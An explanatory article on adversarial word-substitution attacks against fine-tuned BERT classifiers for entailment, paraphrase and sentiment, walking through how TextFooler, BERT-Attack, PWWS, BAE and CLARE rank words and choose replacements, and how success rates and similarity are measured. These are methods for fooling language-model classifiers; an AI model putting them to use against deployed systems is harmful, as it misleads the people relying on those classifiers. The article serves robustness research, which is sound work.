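# Adversarial attacks on fine-tuned BERT for entailment and paraphrase: success rate against similarity to the original

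## What is an adversarial attack on a text classifier, and how is it scored?

An adversarial attack on a text classifier makes small edits to an input until the classifier changes its answer, even though the correct answer stays the same. A text classifier is a model that gives a text, or a pair of texts, one of a few fixed labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example with a single edit in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. A classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, correctly labelled the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "film" was changed to "films". The edited review is an adversarial example, and the classifier under attack is the target model.

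Some published attacks on BERT succeed on nine inputs out of ten. How much this shows about BERT depends on how much the edited texts differ from the originals, and papers do not always define or measure success and difference in the same way.

### BERT and fine-tuning

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT in two stages. The first, pre-training, uses 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, with no labels. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, and the model has to predict them from the words on both sides. Usually the procedure replaces a picked token with a blank, but one time in ten it substitutes a random token, and one time in ten it leaves the original. A model trained this way is called a masked language model. It can propose words that fit a gap, so some attacks on BERT get their replacement words from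 another copy of BERT.

Pre-trained BERT has no output for labels such as "positive" or "entailment", so fine-tuning adds a single layer that produces one. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, has 12 layers and 110 million weights, and it turns an input into a vector of 768 numbers. The added layer multiplies this vector by one row of weights per label and converts the results into probabilities, so a task with three labels needs 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights. Training on labelled examples then adjusts all the weights, old and new. Each task gets its own fine-tuned model, so "BERT on film reviews" and "BERT on entailment" are different classifiers that started from the same pre-trained model, and a robustness figure for one does not apply to the other.

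Entailment and paraphrase tasks involve classifying a pair of sentences. BERT reads the pair as one sequence, with an opening marker before the first sentence and a separator between the two. Each token also carries a learned signal for which sentence it belongs to. Attention runs across the whole sequence, so the representation of a word in one sentence depends on the words of the other. The output layer predicts the label from the final vector at the opening marker, so changing one word in either sentence can shift that vector and change the label.

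### The three families of task

In the narrow sense, text classification means labelling a single text. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, and tested it on several datasets of single texts. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, about 20 words each. IMDB contains whole film reviews, averaging 215 words, and the Yelp reviews average 152. All three datasets label texts as positive or negative. One negative example from MR is "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". AG News contains short news items of about 43 words, sorted into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Length matters because one changed word is about 5% of an average MR sentence but less than 0.5% of an average IMDB review.

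In natural language inference, or entailment, a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presents the SNLI dataset, which contains 570,152 such pairs built from photo captions. Crowdworkers read a caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four more people supplied labels, and the label chosen by at least three of the five became the correct one. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs. An individual label matched the majority 89% of the time, so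 the correct answer is somewhat uncertain even before any attack.

MNLI, also called MultiNLI, uses the same three labels on more varied English. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the dataset, which takes its premises from ten genres. Only five of them appear in the training data: fiction, government documents, magazine articles, telephone calls and travel guides. The matched test set comes from those five genres, while the mismatched set comes from the other five, which include fundraising letters and the 9/11 Commission's report, and so tests the model on styles it did not see in fine-tuning. Papers often report the two accuracies as matched/mismatched. For BERT-base in 2018, Devlin and colleagues reported 84.6/83.4.

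Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. QQP consists of question pairs from the website Quora. In Hugging Face's copy, "What reasons would there be for Christopher Columbus be considered a villain?" and "Why was Christopher Columbus considered a villain?" are labeled "duplicate". MRPC is far smaller, with 5,801 sentence pairs from news stories. *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases* (Dolan and Brockett, 2005) describes its deliberately loose standard for paraphrase. The judges accepted a pair in which both sentences name Charles O. Prince as Mr. Weill's successor, though only one calls Prince a longtime confidant. Requiring each sentence to fully entail the other would have left little except near-identical strings. Even with the looser standard, two judges agreed only 84% of the time.

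Neither paraphrase dataset is balanced. In *GLUE*, a benchmark of nine language tasks, 63% of QQP pairs are not paraphrases, while 68% of MRPC pairs are (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), so papers often report F1, a score that accounts for both missed paraphrases and false alarms, alongside or instead of accuracy. BERT-base's 71.2 on QQP in the original BERT paper is an F1 score and should not be compared with accuracies measured after an attack.

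### The formal definition

Jin and colleagues define a successful edit with two conditions:

F(x_adv) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x_adv) ≥ ε

F is the target model, x is the original text, and x_adv is the edited text. Sim measures how close two texts are in meaning, usually as the cosine similarity between their sentence vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). The similarity threshold ε is the lowest Sim value the attack accepts.

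The formula only tests whether the model's answer changes, so a model that was wrong about x and right about x_adv would also satisfy it. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by starting only from correctly classified inputs, as do Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. A larger problem remains because the formula doesn't include the correct label for x_adv. If the edit changes the correct label and the model changes its answer to match, the attack counts as a success even though the model has made no mistake.

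Jin and colleagues require in their text that a human's answer stay the same, but their formula uses Sim as a proxy for this. The usual reasoning is that texts with the same meaning must have the same label, which is mostly true. Morris and colleagues give an exception in which a classifier separates Modern from Early Modern English, so changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

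Written out in full, with y for the correct label of x, the definition has four conditions:

- F(x) = y
- F(x_adv) ≠ y
- Sim(x, x_adv) ≥ ε
- y is still the answer a careful person would give for x_adv

A program can check the first three conditions thousands of times during a search. The last one needs a human reader, so published success rates are generally based on the conditions that a program can check. Researchers also differ on whether a "valid" example needs human approval. Jin and colleagues call anything that meets their two-part formula a valid adversarial example, while Hauser and colleagues reserve the word for edits that human judges accept.

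An attack can have other constraints besides similarity. Morris and colleagues describe attacks in general as a goal plus any number of yes-or-no constraints, which they group into meaning, grammar, character overlap, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Their example is Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the one on grammar. The goal can also vary. Most attacks on classifiers are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label.

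### What the attacker can observe

Attacks also differ in how much access they need to the target model, which is how Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) sort them in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how strongly each input word affects the model's answer. In a score-based attack, the attacker can only submit texts and get back a probability for each label. In a hard-label (or decision-based) attack, the attacker gets back only the predicted label.

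If the model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.91 for the soccer pair, but 0.60 once the word "sport" is removed, a score-based attacker has good reason to target "sport". A hard-label attacker gets "entailment" both times, so it can't see the drop in probability. Jin and colleagues call their setting black-box, but TextFooler is score-based because it relies on the model's confidence scores.

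Two other settings are less common. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it, and relies on the resulting examples also fooling the real target. *Learning to Attack* (2020) also lists blind attacks, which use no information about the target.

Researchers disagree about which of these is realistic. Maheshwary and colleagues argue that attackers outside a laboratory will rarely get probabilities. *Learning to Attack* objects that both score-based and hard-label attacks normally need thousands of queries per success, which a real service would hardly allow. That estimate fits long documents better than short pairs, since TextFooler averaged 1,134 queries on IMDB reviews and 60 on SNLI.

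Maheshwary and colleagues also change the definition, making similarity the quantity to maximise. Their attack first finds any text that the model gets wrong, however clumsy, and then looks for the wrongly classified text with the highest Sim to the original. Jin and colleagues' formula only sets a minimum similarity, ε, so it counts a text just above ε the same as a nearly identical one.

### The measures

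Attack papers report some or all of six numbers. The right-hand column gives them for one experiment from 2019.

| Measure | Definition | TextFooler against BERT on SNLI, from Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Share of test examples the model gets right before the attack | 89.4% |
| After-attack accuracy | Share of all test examples the model still gets right once the attack has run | 4.0% |
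| Attack success rate | Share of attacked, originally correct examples for which the attack finds an input that fools the model within the attack's own constraints | 95.5% (computed below) |
| Perturbation rate | Changed words as a share of the words in the text | 18.5% |
| Similarity score | Average closeness in meaning of original and edited text, here by USE | 0.45 |
| Queries | Average number of texts submitted to the model per example | 60 |

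Jin and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 randomly chosen test examples, so the percentages convert directly into counts. BERT got 894 pairs right before the attack and 40 after it. The 106 pairs it got wrong from the start drop out, because they offer nothing to attack. The attack therefore succeeded on 854 of 894 pairs:

(89.4 − 4.0) / 89.4 = 95.5%

Dividing the 854 successes by all 1,000 pairs instead gives 85.4%. Adding the 106 pairs the model got wrong before the attack gives 96.0%. The gaps are wider for weaker models. If an attack lowers accuracy from 70% to 10%, it succeeds on 85.7% of the pairs the model originally got right, or 60% of all pairs, and the model ends up wrong on 90% of all pairs.

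Papers word the denominator differently. Jin and colleagues divide wrong predictions by "the total number of adversarial examples", and *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) uses nearly the same phrase. Hauser and colleagues divide successful attacks by attempted ones. Judging by their reported numbers, the Jin and Hauser papers very probably both divide by the examples that the model got right before the attack. For InferSent, an older entailment model whose accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%, Jin and colleagues report a success rate of 95.8%, which matches the conversion above; counting all wrong answers would give 96.5%. Hauser and colleagues sampled 1,000 AG News items and report a rate of 84.99%. No whole number out of 1,000 gives that rate, but 810 out of 953 does, and their other three AG News rates also fit a denominator of 953.

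The perturbation rate depends on which text is counted in the denominator. Jin and colleagues give the average text length in SNLI as 8 words. Bowman and colleagues counted an average of 14.1 tokens in the premise and 8.3 in the hypothesis, so the 8 must refer to the hypothesis alone. A rate of 18.5% is then about one and a half words. The same edit would be under 7% of the premise and hypothesis combined.

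After-attack accuracy can also fall far below guessing. A classifier that answered "entailment" to every SNLI pair would be right about a third of the time, and no attack could lower its score because its answer would never change. BERT's accuracy can fall to 4.0% because the attack searches for edits to each pair separately and stops when one produces a wrong answer. The figure is a worst case over the edits tried, and it does not predict accuracy on text that happens to contain unusual synonyms.

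The success rate counts only edits that meet the attack's own constraints, so it depends heavily on how strict those constraints are. Hauser and colleagues ran two attacks against the same fine-tuned BERT on AG News, both of which draw their replacement words from a masked language model. BERT-Attack, which accepts any edit with a USE similarity of at least 0.2, succeeded 79.43% of the time, while BAE, which requires at least 0.936, succeeded 14.27% of the time.

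## How do attacks choose the words to change?

An attack that edits words has to choose which words to change and what to replace them with. It can't test every combination, because a 20-word sentence with 50 possible replacements for each word has 51^20 versions, or about 10^34. This section covers five score-based attacks: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS, BAE and CLARE.

### The four parts of an attack

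*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) is a software library that builds attacks from four interchangeable parts. The goal function defines success, which for the attacks here means any wrong label. The transformation generates candidate edits, such as swapping a word for a thesaurus synonym or deleting a letter. The constraints reject some of these, such as edits that change the part of speech or fall below the similarity threshold. The search method sets which candidates are submitted to the target model, and in what order. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the same scheme.

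In one example from the library's paper, a sentiment classifier built on BERT labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. TextFooler's transformation lists "spotless" as a near-synonym of "perfect". The swap passes the constraints, so the search submits "Spotless performance by the actor" to the classifier. It labels the new sentence negative with 100% confidence, which meets the attack's goal.

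Eight of the 16 published attacks that the library reproduces use greedy search with word importance ranking. This method ranks the words by how much they affect the model's answer, then works down the list, changing one word at a time and keeping the best change it finds for each. It never revises an earlier change. For the 20-word sentence with 50 candidates per word, the search takes at most 1,000 queries, plus 21 for the ranking. TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS all search this way, so they differ mainly in how they rank the words, where their candidates come from and which candidates they reject.

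### TextFooler

TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and submits the shortened text to the target model. For a word w in a text x with correct label y, Jin and colleagues define the importance score as

I(w) = P(y | x) − P(y | x without w)

where P is the model's probability for a label. This version applies when the model still answers y after the deletion. If the answer changes to another label z, the score also includes the rise in z's probability:

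I(w) = [P(y | x) − P(y | x without w)] + [P(z | x without w) − P(z | x)]

Suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 and "neutral" 0.05. If deleting one word lowers "contradiction" to 0.60, that word scores 0.30. If deleting another lowers "contradiction" to 0.30 and raises "neutral" to 0.60, the answer changes, and the word's score is the fall plus the rise, 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15. This moves words that can change the answer by themselves towards the top of the list. TextFooler then removes stop words such as "the", "when" and "none" from the list, because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

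TextFooler takes the most important word it has not yet tried and looks up its 50 nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors. Jin and colleagues use counter-fitted vectors, which Mrkšić and colleagues published in 2016. These are existing vectors adjusted with lists of synonyms and antonyms, so that synonyms move closer together and antonyms move apart. Without this adjustment, opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" would be close together because they occur in similar contexts.

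Each spelling still has only one vector, even if the word has several meanings. Jin and colleagues list a failure in which the attack changes "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is close to "show" when "show" means giving evidence, but here it means displaying something.

Two checks then remove some of the candidates. The first keeps only words with the same part of speech as the original. The second puts each candidate into the sentence and rejects it if the USE similarity between the new text and the text just before this edit is too low. In "like a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot", but chose "mise" when the USE check was switched off.

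TextFooler submits the surviving candidates to the target model. If any change the model's answer, it picks the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stops. If none do, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label, or leaves the word unchanged if none lowers it, and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the word list without changing the answer.

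A published example from SNLI needs only one swap. The premise describes two small boys in blue soccer uniforms washing their hands, and the hypothesis is "The boys are in band uniforms". The algorithm handles it as follows:

1. It submits the full hypothesis once, then six more times with a different word missing each time. The premise stays the same throughout.
2. It drops the stop words "The", "are" and "in", which leaves "boys", "band" and "uniforms".
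3. It works down the ranking to "uniforms". Either this word came first or no replacement for the words above it helped, because otherwise the final sentence would contain another change.
4. It finds "garment" among the neighbours. Both words are nouns, so "garment" passes the part-of-speech check even though one word is plural and the other singular.
5. It submits "The boys are in band garment", and BERT's answer changes. If other candidates also changed the answer, "garment" had the highest similarity score among them.

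Changing one of the six words gives a perturbation rate of 16.7%. If "uniforms" came first in the ranking, the attack used at most 57 queries (7 + 50), close to TextFooler's average of 60 on SNLI.

Jin and colleagues also measured how much the ranking contributes by having TextFooler pick words at random, while keeping the share of changed words and the replacement step the same.

| BERT's accuracy | MR | AG News | SNLI |
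|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 86.0% | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| After TextFooler with ranked words | 11.5% | 12.5% | 4.0% |
| After TextFooler with random words | 68.3% | 80.8% | 59.2% |

On SNLI, the random version lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 59.2%, so it succeeded on 33.8% of the pairs that BERT originally got right, compared with 95.5% for the ranked version. On AG News, the random version succeeded on only 14.2%. SNLI hypotheses have just a few content words, which probably explains why choosing words at random works more often there.

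### BERT-Attack

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gets its replacement words from a second copy of BERT that has been pre-trained but not fine-tuned. It ranks words much as TextFooler does, but it masks each word instead of deleting it. A word's score is the drop in the correct label's logit, the output layer's value before conversion into a probability. The attack then edits only a fixed share of the words, taken from the top of the ranking.

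BERT-Attack generates candidate replacements by running the whole unmasked sentence through pre-trained BERT once and taking the K most probable words at every position (K is 48 in TextAttack's version). BERT can make predictions for unmasked words because its pre-training included predicting some tokens that were left in view.

Li, Ma and colleagues use the sentence "I like the cat" to explain why BERT-Attack doesn't mask the word it replaces. With "cat" masked, "dog" would be just as good a guess, but leaving "cat" in the input should make the predictions closer to it in meaning. Running the model once on the unmasked text is also faster than running it separately with each word masked. BERT-Attack took 16 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42 for TextFooler and 2,582 for a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines a population of edited texts.

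Rarer words need an extra step because BERT's tokenizer splits them into pieces. With 48 candidates for each piece, a two-piece word has 48² = 2,304 combinations and a three-piece word has 110,592. BERT-Attack scores the combinations by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and keeps the K most fluent ones. When Li, Ma and colleagues removed this step, the attack had to skip split words, and BERT's accuracy under attack on MNLI premises rose from 11.9% to 14.7%.

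As published, BERT-Attack stops at the first candidate that changes the model's answer, whereas TextFooler tests all the candidates for a word and picks the successful one most similar to the original. This helps explain why BERT-Attack needed only 16 queries per SNLI hypothesis, but it also means BERT-Attack may miss a more similar replacement later in the list.

The candidates usually fit the sentence, because pre-training teaches BERT to give high probabilities to words that people write in that position. But antonyms often occur in the same positions. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "the food was good", where a masked language model may well propose "bad" for "good". Keeping the original word in the input helps only partly, since its antonyms are closely related to it.

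Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some candidates are antonyms or unrelated words. They remove antonyms with a dictionary, but only in sentiment tasks, even though an antonym can change the correct label just as easily in entailment. Hauser and colleagues conclude from human ratings that taking the top 48 or 50 proposals doesn't work without an additional constraint on word similarity.

Some edits are mild, though. In one MNLI example, the hypothesis was that all the rooms have balconies. BERT-Attack replaced "Some" with "Many" in the premise "Some rooms have balconies", and BERT's answer changed from contradiction to neutral.

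Li, Ma and colleagues also tested the ranking, on MNLI, and found a smaller effect than Jin and colleagues had. BERT's accuracy after the attack was 7.9% with ranked words, 20.2% with random words and 27.2% with the least important words first. But the share of changed words also rose, from 8.8% to 12.2% and 15.0%, whereas Jin and colleagues had held it fixed. Together, the two experiments suggest that ranking mostly reduces the number of words an attack needs to change. An attack that can keep changing words will often succeed even if it starts with poorly chosen ones, but the resulting text is less similar to the original.

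### PWWS

The probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) attack takes its synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*). Ren, Deng and colleagues tested it on older neural networks, and later researchers applied it to BERT.

PWWS also swaps named entities, such as people and places. It replaces an entity with the most frequent one of the same type that never occurs in training texts with the correct label. A city in a sports report, for example, could become the most common city that appears only in other kinds of news. The swap keeps the grammar intact but changes a fact in the text, so it isn't an ordinary synonym replacement.

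TextFooler and BERT-Attack rank words before they look at any replacements. PWWS first finds the best synonym for every word, meaning the one that lowers the probability of the correct label most. Call this drop ΔP_i for the i-th word. It then computes the word's saliency S_i, the drop in probability when an "unknown word" token replaces the word. The order of replacement depends on both:

H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i

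The softmax converts the saliencies into positive weights that sum to 1 and don't differ very much. Two words with saliencies of 0.5 and 0.1 get weights in a ratio of e^0.4, or about 1.5 to 1. A saliency is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and no two weights can differ by more than a factor of e², about 7.4. The drops ΔP_i, which measure the effect of each synonym, can differ by a much larger factor, so they will often affect the order more than the saliencies do.

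PWWS then makes the replacements in this order until the label changes. It has already chosen each synonym by testing it in the original text, and it keeps that synonym even after other words have changed. TextFooler instead tests its candidates in the partly edited text.

Ren and colleagues compared this order with ranking by saliency alone, using the same WordNet synonyms. For a convolutional network on IMDB, switching from saliency alone to this order lowered accuracy after the attack from 9.64% to 5.50% and the share of changed words from 14.38% to 3.81%. The differences were smaller on AG News, where accuracy fell from 59.70% to 56.72% and the share of changed words from 20.21% to 16.76%. Ranking also reduced the number of edits for BERT-Attack.

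PWWS has no part-of-speech check and no similarity threshold, so it relies on WordNet to preserve the meaning. WordNet groups words by sense, but PWWS doesn't check which sense the sentence uses. In one successful attack, it changed "funny as hell" to "laughable as hell" in a favourable film review, and the model's answer went from positive to negative. The two words are synonyms in one sense, but "laughable" is usually an insult when said of a film.

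### BAE

BAE also uses pre-trained BERT to suggest replacements, but it masks the original word first. It ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does, takes the 50 most probable fillers for the mask, and rejects those that bring the USE similarity below 0.8. Replacements must also have the same part of speech as the original word. Because BERT's predictions depend only on the surrounding words, "good" and "bad" are both likely fillers for the same blank, and only the similarity threshold could reject the wrong one.

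BAE can insert words as well as replace them, by placing a mask to the left or right of an important word. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested four versions: replacing only (BAE-R), inserting only (BAE-I), doing either one at each word (BAE-R/I), and doing both at each word (BAE-R+I). On MR, 24.3% of the test sentences fooled BERT when attacked with BAE-R/I but not with BAE-R, and 12.9% did so with BAE-R/I but not with BAE-I. BAE-R/I also succeeded on 5.7% of the test sentences where both BAE-R and BAE-I failed.

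Insertion leaves all the original words in place, which helps keep the similarity score high. For BERT on MR, average similarity was 0.958 for BAE-I, which inserts words, and 0.871 for BAE-R, which replaces them. One insertion attack changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". "Platform" makes little sense and the other two insertions only add praise, but BERT changed its answer from positive to negative.

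### CLARE

CLARE adds a third operation, merging, which replaces two neighbouring words with one. "New York" could become "York" or "Seattle". Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, allow merging only within noun phrases, which they found gives more grammatical results. They use a small version of RoBERTa, a masked language model closely related to BERT, to fill the masks.

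A word z can fill a mask only if it meets two conditions:

P_MLM(z | masked text) > k and Sim(x, x_z) > ℓ

P_MLM is the masked language model's probability, and x_z is the text with z filled in. The threshold k ensures the word fits the context, and ℓ is the similarity threshold. Among the words that pass both thresholds, CLARE picks the one that gives the correct label the lowest probability.

CLARE does this for all three operations at every position, so a text of n words has up to 3n possible edits. It keeps the most damaging edit at each position and applies them one by one, starting with the edit that lowers the probability of the correct label most. Like PWWS, it ranks completed edits rather than words. Li, Zhang and colleagues think this ordering explains why CLARE had a slightly higher success rate than BERT-Attack on AG News (66.7% against 63.4%) even when they limited it to replacing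 words. The two attacks also differ in their language model and in masking, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order.

Removing parts of CLARE had these effects on attacks against BERT on AG News:

| Version of CLARE | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 79.1% | 6.1% | 0.76 |
| Insert only | 68.1% | 7.2% | 0.74 |
| Replace only | 66.7% | 7.7% | 0.72 |
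| Merge only | 47.2% | 6.2% | 0.79 |
| No similarity threshold | 82.4% | 6.9% | 0.70 |
| No language-model threshold | 95.7% | 6.8% | 0.61 |

For the last row, Li, Zhang and colleagues drew 200 random tokens as candidates and applied only the similarity threshold. The success rate rose by more than 16 percentage points, but the average perplexity of the edited texts nearly doubled, from 86 to 163. So an attack on BERT succeeds more often when the new words don't have to fit the sentence, and a high success rate may partly reflect poor text.

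For sentence pairs, CLARE edits the longer sentence and skips words that appear in both, because an entailment often depends on shared names and numbers. TextAttack's implementation of TextFooler edits only the hypothesis. Li, Ma and colleagues attack the premise and the hypothesis in separate experiments, and argue that BERT-Attack is better suited to premises because premises provide more context.

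TextFooler and CLARE changed the same MNLI premise in very different ways. In the original, a woman says "Let me try it", snaps her fingers and speaks a magic word, "but nothing happened". TextFooler turned the opening into "Authorisation me attempting it" and changed several other words. CLARE inserted one word, giving "but nothing unexpected happened". Both edits changed BERT's prediction from neutral to contradiction. CLARE's version is far more fluent, but "nothing unexpected happened" does not mean the same thing as "nothing happened".

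### Differences between the papers and the code

Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE through the TextAttack library, whose versions of attacks don't always match the original papers. Their results, and those of others who use the library, may therefore differ from what the attacks would produce as published.

Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler requires a replacement word to have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original word. Hauser and colleagues give the threshold as 0.5, as does the TextAttack library. A comment in TextAttack's source code discusses an error in the TextFooler program, so the library's developers had evidently studied that program. The TextFooler program therefore probably uses 0.5, which would mean that the published attack accepted looser synonyms than the paper states.

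The error made the sentence check much stricter. Angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between two sentence vectors in radians. According to the comment, TextFooler's code leaves out the division by π, so it computes 1 − θ and requires the result to be at least 0.5. This limits the angle to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees (a cosine of 0.878). With the correct formula, a threshold of 0.5 would have allowed angles up to 90 degrees (a cosine of 0).

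TextAttack's version also applies the sentence check to a window of 15 words around the edit, and skips it for shorter texts. If the original program does the same and checks only the hypothesis, the check would rarely apply on SNLI, where hypotheses average 8 words. That would fit Jin and colleagues' finding that removing the check lowered BERT's after-attack accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR, but only from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. They noticed a similar contrast in the similarity scores, and attributed it to USE being less sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences.

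TextAttack's part-of-speech check is looser than the paper's description suggests, because it lets nouns and verbs replace each other. This would allow another error that Jin and colleagues list, in which "A man with headphones is biking" becomes "A man with headphones is motorcycle". Their own explanation is that "biking" can be either a noun or a verb.

TextAttack's BAE only replaces words, so it corresponds to BAE-R and lacks the insertions that made the other versions stronger. Its similarity threshold is 0.936338 instead of the paper's 0.8. This equals 1 − 0.2/π, the result of correcting 0.8 for the missing π. That correction produces an angular similarity, but TextAttack uses the number as a cosine. The low success rate of BAE in Hauser and colleagues' experiments is therefore a result for BAE-R at this threshold. TextAttack's PWWS leaves out the named-entity swaps because they require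 the full dataset and its labels.

TextAttack's reproduction of TextFooler on SNLI had a success rate of 96.3%, close to the original 95.5%. Its perturbation rate was much lower, at 7.2% compared with 18.5%. However, TextAttack probably counts the words of both sentences, while Jin and colleagues count only those of the hypothesis, so the two versions may well have changed a similar number of words.

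## How far does BERT's accuracy fall on entailment and classification?

TextFooler and BERT-Attack both cut BERT's accuracy below 20% on every dataset in the table below. The figures come from Jin and colleagues (2019) and Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), except the success rates, which are the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. On SNLI and MNLI (the matched set), the attacks edited only the hypothesis, so the lengths and shares of changed words refer to the hypothesis alone.

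| Dataset | Average words | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries | USE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 8 | TextFooler | 89.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 18.5% | 60 | 0.45 |
| SNLI | 8 | BERT-Attack | 89.4% | 7.4% | 91.7% | 12.4% | 16 | 0.40 |
| MNLI | 11 | TextFooler | 85.1% | 9.6% | 88.7% | 15.2% | 78 | 0.57 |
| MNLI | 11 | BERT-Attack | 85.1% | 7.9% | 90.7% | 8.8% | 19 | 0.55 |
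| MR | 20 | TextFooler | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 | 0.65 |
| AG News | 43 | TextFooler | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 | 0.57 |
| AG News | 43 | BERT-Attack | 94.2% | 10.6% | 88.7% | 15.4% | 213 | 0.63 |
| Yelp | 152 | TextFooler | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 | 0.74 |
| Yelp | 157 | BERT-Attack | 95.6% | 5.1% | 94.7% | 4.1% | 273 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 215 | TextFooler | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 0.86 |
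| IMDB | 215 | BERT-Attack | 90.9% | 11.4% | 87.5% | 4.4% | 454 | 0.86 |
| Fake news | 885 | TextFooler | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 | 0.76 |
| Fake news | 885 | BERT-Attack | 97.8% | 15.5% | 84.2% | 1.1% | 1,558 | 0.81 |

BERT kept the most accuracy on the fake news dataset, where a model has to label whole articles as real or fake. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler could easily make the model label a real article as fake, but that the reverse was much harder.

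Jin and colleagues give BERT's original accuracy on Yelp as 97.0% in their table but 95.6% in their text. Li, Ma and colleagues also use 95.6%. TextFooler's success rate is about 93% with either figure.

BERT-Attack left BERT with lower accuracy than TextFooler did on every dataset that both papers cover except SNLI, and it always changed fewer words. Its similarity scores were at least as high as TextFooler's on the longer texts, but slightly lower on the hypotheses.

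BERT resisted TextFooler better than older networks did when classifying single texts, but not on SNLI. On IMDB, TextFooler reduced a convolutional network to 0.0% accuracy and BERT to 13.6%. On SNLI, it reduced BERT to 4.0%, compared with 3.5% for InferSent and 5.1% for ESIM, two older entailment models.

Using a larger BERT barely helped on IMDB, where BERT-Attack succeeded on 87.4% of the reviews that BERT-large originally classified correctly, compared with 87.5% for BERT-base. Further training on adversarial examples helped somewhat, raising accuracy under TextFooler from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI and accuracy under BERT-Attack from 7.9% to 23.1% on MNLI.

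### Text length

TextFooler's attack left BERT with its lowest accuracy on SNLI, where the similarity score was also lowest, at 0.45. The score on IMDB was 0.86, even though TextFooler changed about 13 words of an average review (6.1% of 215) and only about one and a half words of an average SNLI hypothesis (18.5% of 8). The review still has about 200 of its original words, whereas the hypothesis has only six or seven.

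These word counts are rough because each is the product of two averages. Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler changed ten words or fewer per IMDB review. The average could be ten if TextFooler needed to change a smaller share of the words in longer reviews.

Short texts also get lower scores when the share of changed words is the same. Three of Jin and colleagues' experiments changed about 15% of the words:

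| Texts | Average words | Target model | Words changed | USE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI hypotheses | 11 | BERT | 15.2% | 0.57 |
| MR sentences | 20 | LSTM | 14.9% | 0.67 |
| AG News items | 43 | Convolutional network | 15.2% | 0.76 |

The target models differ, which affects the words the attack picks, but USE compares the two texts without the target model. The increase seems to level off after this, since Yelp reviews scored 0.74 with 13.9% of their words changed.

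Attacks with the same similarity score can change very different numbers of words. TextFooler's attacks on BERT averaged 0.57 in similarity to the original text on both MNLI and AG News, but they changed fewer than two words per MNLI hypothesis and nine or ten per AG News item.

Text length explains accuracy after the attack less well. BERT's accuracy fell to 6.6% on Yelp, lower than on MNLI, although Yelp reviews are about 14 times as long as MNLI hypotheses. Texts in MR, AG News and IMDB differ in length by up to a factor of ten, but BERT's accuracy on all three fell to between 11.5% and 13.6%.

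Length could still matter indirectly, because TextFooler's similarity check probably skips most SNLI hypotheses. As a rough test, Jin and colleagues' results can be compared with and without the check. Removing it shrank the gap in BERT's after-attack accuracy between SNLI and MR from 7.5 percentage points to 2.6, but shrank the gap between SNLI and IMDB only from 9.6 to 7.6. The check therefore seems to account for most of SNLI's gap with MR but little of its gap with IMDB.

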